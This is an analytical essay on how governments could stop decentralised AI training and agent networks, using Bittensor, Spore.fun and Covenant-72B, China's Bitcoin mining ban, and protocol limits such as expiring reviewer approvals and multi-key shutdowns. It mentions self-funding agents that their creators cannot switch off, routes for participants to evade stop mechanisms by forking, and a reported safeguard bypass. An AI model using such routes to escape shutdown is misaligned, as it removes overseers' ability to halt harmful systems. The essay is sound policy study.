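Bittensor is the clearest test because it presents itself as decentralised but a small group controls it. Bittensor's *Governance* says that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control upgrades and other protected operations, and that participants can't currently vote on the ledger. Another Bittensor page associates upgrade control with the Rao Foundation instead. A court might have to establish which organisation's officers to name, but it wouldn't have to pursue a crowd of anonymous participants. Bittensor's developers also halted ordinary transactions in 2024, so at that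 time they could have obeyed an order to stop the ledger.

Spore.fun fits Hu and Rong's argument better. Its self-funding agents run inside protected areas of processors and have produced five generations of new agents. The people who launched them can't inspect them, take their money or switch them off. The machines' owners can still cut the power, although they may not know which machine is running which agent. A shutdown order would have to reach many owners, or the company that makes the processors.

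A project's operator can also lose the ability to stop a model's spread while remaining easy to find. During the Covenant-72B run, a government could have found the validator's operator and ordered it to stop. After Covenant AI published the weights, the company was just as easy to find but couldn't recall them. Any contributor could also have published an unfinished copy earlier. An order to stop such a run is therefore most useful at the beginning, when the copies are still poor, but that is also when the government knows least about what the model will be able to do.

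### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In June 2021, China's government banned Bitcoin mining, the work of adding blocks to Bitcoin's ledger by guessing the answers to puzzles. At the time, China had more mining than any other country. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives China's share of the world's mining power before the ban, and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) gives later estimates from the same research programme.

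| Date | China's estimated share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | About 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

The ban disrupted Bitcoin. Its total mining power fell to 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had risen to 194, almost its earlier level, and in February 2022 it reached a new high. American mining power rose from 26 exahashes per second in June to 43 in August. Many Chinese miners were already used to moving. Rauchs describes them carrying their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan each rainy season to use cheap hydropower. This migration raised Sichuan's share of Chinese mining from 15% to 61% during 2020.

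How much mining stopped inside China is less certain. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance inferred miners' locations from the internet addresses they used to connect to mining pools, which combine miners' work and share the rewards. According to the Centre's *Methodology*, the participating pools covered only 32% to 38% of the world's mining power, and the researchers assumed that the rest was distributed similarly. Miners can also hide their location by sending traffic through another country. The Centre estimated that 3% of mining in January 2022 was in Germany and 2% in Ireland, although its researchers knew of no significant mining in either.

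The fall to zero was therefore probably at least partly an illusion. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance points out that miners could hardly have found or built enough hidden sites in one month to reach 22% by September. More likely, many kept working all summer behind foreign internet addresses, then switched to local ones when they felt safer. Longer routes delay a miner's messages and reduce its income, so miners had a reason to switch back.

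China's share of the world's mining power roughly halved between April 2021 and January 2022, but it had already been falling quickly before the ban. Some mining has continued since. Bitcoin News, a trade publication, cites an estimate from the mining company Luxor that China's share was 14% in late 2025. Luxor may measure location differently, so its figure can't be reliably compared with Cambridge's earlier ones.

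Kazakhstan stopped its miners more abruptly than China did, but with much more disruption. It had attracted many of the miners leaving China, and its share reached 18% in August 2021. The following winter, power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners there to suspend work. The shutdown also cut off everybody else's internet, and the physical measures that Long mentions as a last resort have the same problem of affecting people outside the network.

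Hu and Rong expect AI activity to move as Bitcoin mining did, but owners of AI hardware might respond differently. The owner of a Bitcoin machine had to move it, hide it or lose most of its value. If a government banned open AI networks, a GPU owner could rent the same GPUs to an approved cloud company, and would have less reason to break the law. Export controls might also stop the owner from moving advanced chips to another country.

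A mining machine can work alone over an ordinary internet connection. Each contributor to the Covenant-72B training run, by contrast, had to download over 30 gigabytes per round. That traffic would be harder to hide, and a run can fail if too many contributors leave at once. Running a finished model on one machine is much more like mining, so a ban would probably do more to stop large collective training runs than to keep people from using models they already downloaded.

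Mining rewards could help an AI network recover from a ban, as they helped Bitcoin. When China's ban drove miners out, the remaining miners received a larger share of the rewards. Bittensor also divides newly issued tokens among those earning on a subnet, so if one country's miners left, miners elsewhere could receive more tokens. They would earn more money only if the ban didn't lower the token's price too much.

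### Putting limits in the protocol

Hu and Rong conclude that governments should rely less on telling people what to do and more on limits built into the networks. Unlike a speed limit, a barrier between lanes works even if drivers don't understand or intend to obey it. Similarly, a blockchain's software doesn't record a payment that breaks its rules, so no money moves.

In May 2026, Hu and Rong discussed two proposed standards for AI agents on Ethereum. Both were drafts at the time, and neither was widely used. ERC-8004 would create registers of agents' identities, reputations and verified work. An unregistered agent couldn't build a reputation in that system or be found through it. ERC-8183 would hold a customer's payment until an evaluator confirmed that the agent had done the job. Developers could add other conditions, such as a minimum reputation the agent must have before a job can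 start.

A training network could use the same approach to build in a way to stop:

1. The smart contract that coordinates a run divides the training into short periods.
2. Before each period, an independent reviewer examines the latest version of the model.
3. The reviewer signs an approval that expires when the period ends.
4. Without a current approval, the contract doesn't open another period or pay anyone for further work.

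Such a run would stop by default, so nobody would have to find the organiser. But the contract could check only the reviewer's signature, not whether the model was safe. Somebody would have to choose a competent reviewer and prevent the organiser from bribing them. Contributors could also keep training outside the contract if they found another way to coordinate and get paid.

The proposal also needs someone to impose its rule, which has no effect until node operators install it. Hu and Rong would have governments focus on the people who build the systems others depend on, including blockchain maintainers and makers of protected processors. These builders are fewer than the participants and easier to find. Hu and Rong accept that governments would still have to persuade or order them to act. The proposal therefore gives governments little help where the builders are anonymous, live in an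 uncooperative country or have already given up control.

Participants who dislike a limit can fork the network and remove the limit from their copy. If 60 of 70 contributors opposed the limit, they could restart from a saved copy and leave the original run with too few machines. If only five objected, they would probably have to accept the limit or give up. A limit written only in software therefore needs broad support among the people it restricts. A limit enforced by the chips, such as an expiring licence, could survive a fork because the new network would have to use the same hardware.

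Hu and Rong set four conditions that such limits should meet to be acceptable. Applied to Bittensor's upgrade system, they identify several weaknesses:

| Condition | What it requires | Bittensor in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People have properly authorised those who make the rules | Three key holders decide, without a vote on the ledger |
| Contestability | People can challenge a rule and get it changed | Participants can complain, leave or fork |
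| Transparency | People can understand what a rule does and why it exists | Upgrades are visible, but the reasons may not be |
| Non-domination | Nobody can use the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others | Participants depend on the key holders' restraint |

Bittensor's developers have proposed a replacement. According to Taostats, 20 appointed community members could propose changes. Three people would then have seven days to consider each proposal, and two would have to approve it. A group drawn from the top 16 subnet owners and top 16 validators would review it next. The code was still unfinished on 11 June 2026. The plan would involve more people but favour the network's largest participants, and Hu and Rong warn that voting by wealth can exclude everyone else.

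The conditions may also delay an urgent shutdown. A seven-day review gives people time to object to an unjust order, but it could let a dangerous model operate for another week. One compromise is to let a small group pause a run immediately for a fixed time. The run would then resume unless a broader body had approved a longer stop. The pause would have to be long enough for that body to examine the evidence.

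### Whether a stop should be possible

Supporters of a shutdown power point to the risk of irreversible harm, such as a criminal using a model to attack hospitals or a model pursuing aims that its developers never intended. Kryś and colleagues describe arguments for keeping the ability to stop both training and use in such cases. Developers may learn that a model is dangerous only after thousands of machines are running it. The time and money lost to a mistaken pause are less serious than the deaths that could follow if there were no way to pause.

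Opponents worry about who would have the power to stop a network. Long notes that most users of a leading model live outside the country that regulates its developer, so they have no vote on the rules that affect them. Kryś and colleagues think cheap, collectively owned models could keep people and countries from losing economic and political power. A network that no government can close would be especially valuable to people whom a government has unfairly excluded.

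Opponents can cite a US government order from June 2026 as a recent example. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the AI company received a letter on 12 June ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including US residents and its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said it had to withdraw both models from all customers to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

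Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration of the method, which found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, the department allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the company had withdrawn it, and customers were due to get it back the next day (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6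 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

Critics can fairly call the cut-off arbitrary in its effects, since it removed the models from Americans the order didn't cover and from foreigners nobody had accused of anything. It is harder to judge whether officials had a good reason to act, because the government's evidence isn't public and the claim that the flaw was minor comes from Anthropic, which wanted to restore its service. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune that officials had worked to protect security and America's lead in AI.

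An open network would have given the affected customers only a partial substitute. They could have rented GPUs on Akash and run a published model, which the order didn't restrict. But Covenant-72B was much weaker than Fable 5, and Anthropic's other models remained available. How well open compute protects against such orders therefore depends mainly on whether anyone publishes good models.

The order is also consistent with the case for a shutdown power. If the flaw had been serious, the government could have limited the harm by contacting one company, which wouldn't have worked for a published model. Anthropic objected to how the government used its power, but it supports letting the government block unsafe models and wants a law to set out a fair and transparent process based on technical evidence.

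Dividing the power to stop a network among several people could reduce the risk of abuse. Suppose five people each hold a key that can help stop it, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to stop a dangerous model and a 20% chance of agreeing to an unjustified request.

| Keys needed | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of approving an unjustified stop |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Almost 100% | 67% |
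| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring three of the five keys gives a much better balance than requiring one or all five, but this depends on the holders deciding independently. If three of them lived in the same country, its government could stop the network on its own by pressuring them. Choosing holders from rival countries would make that harder and would give people outside the United States a say. But it could also lead some holders to refuse a justified stop because a rival government had asked for it.
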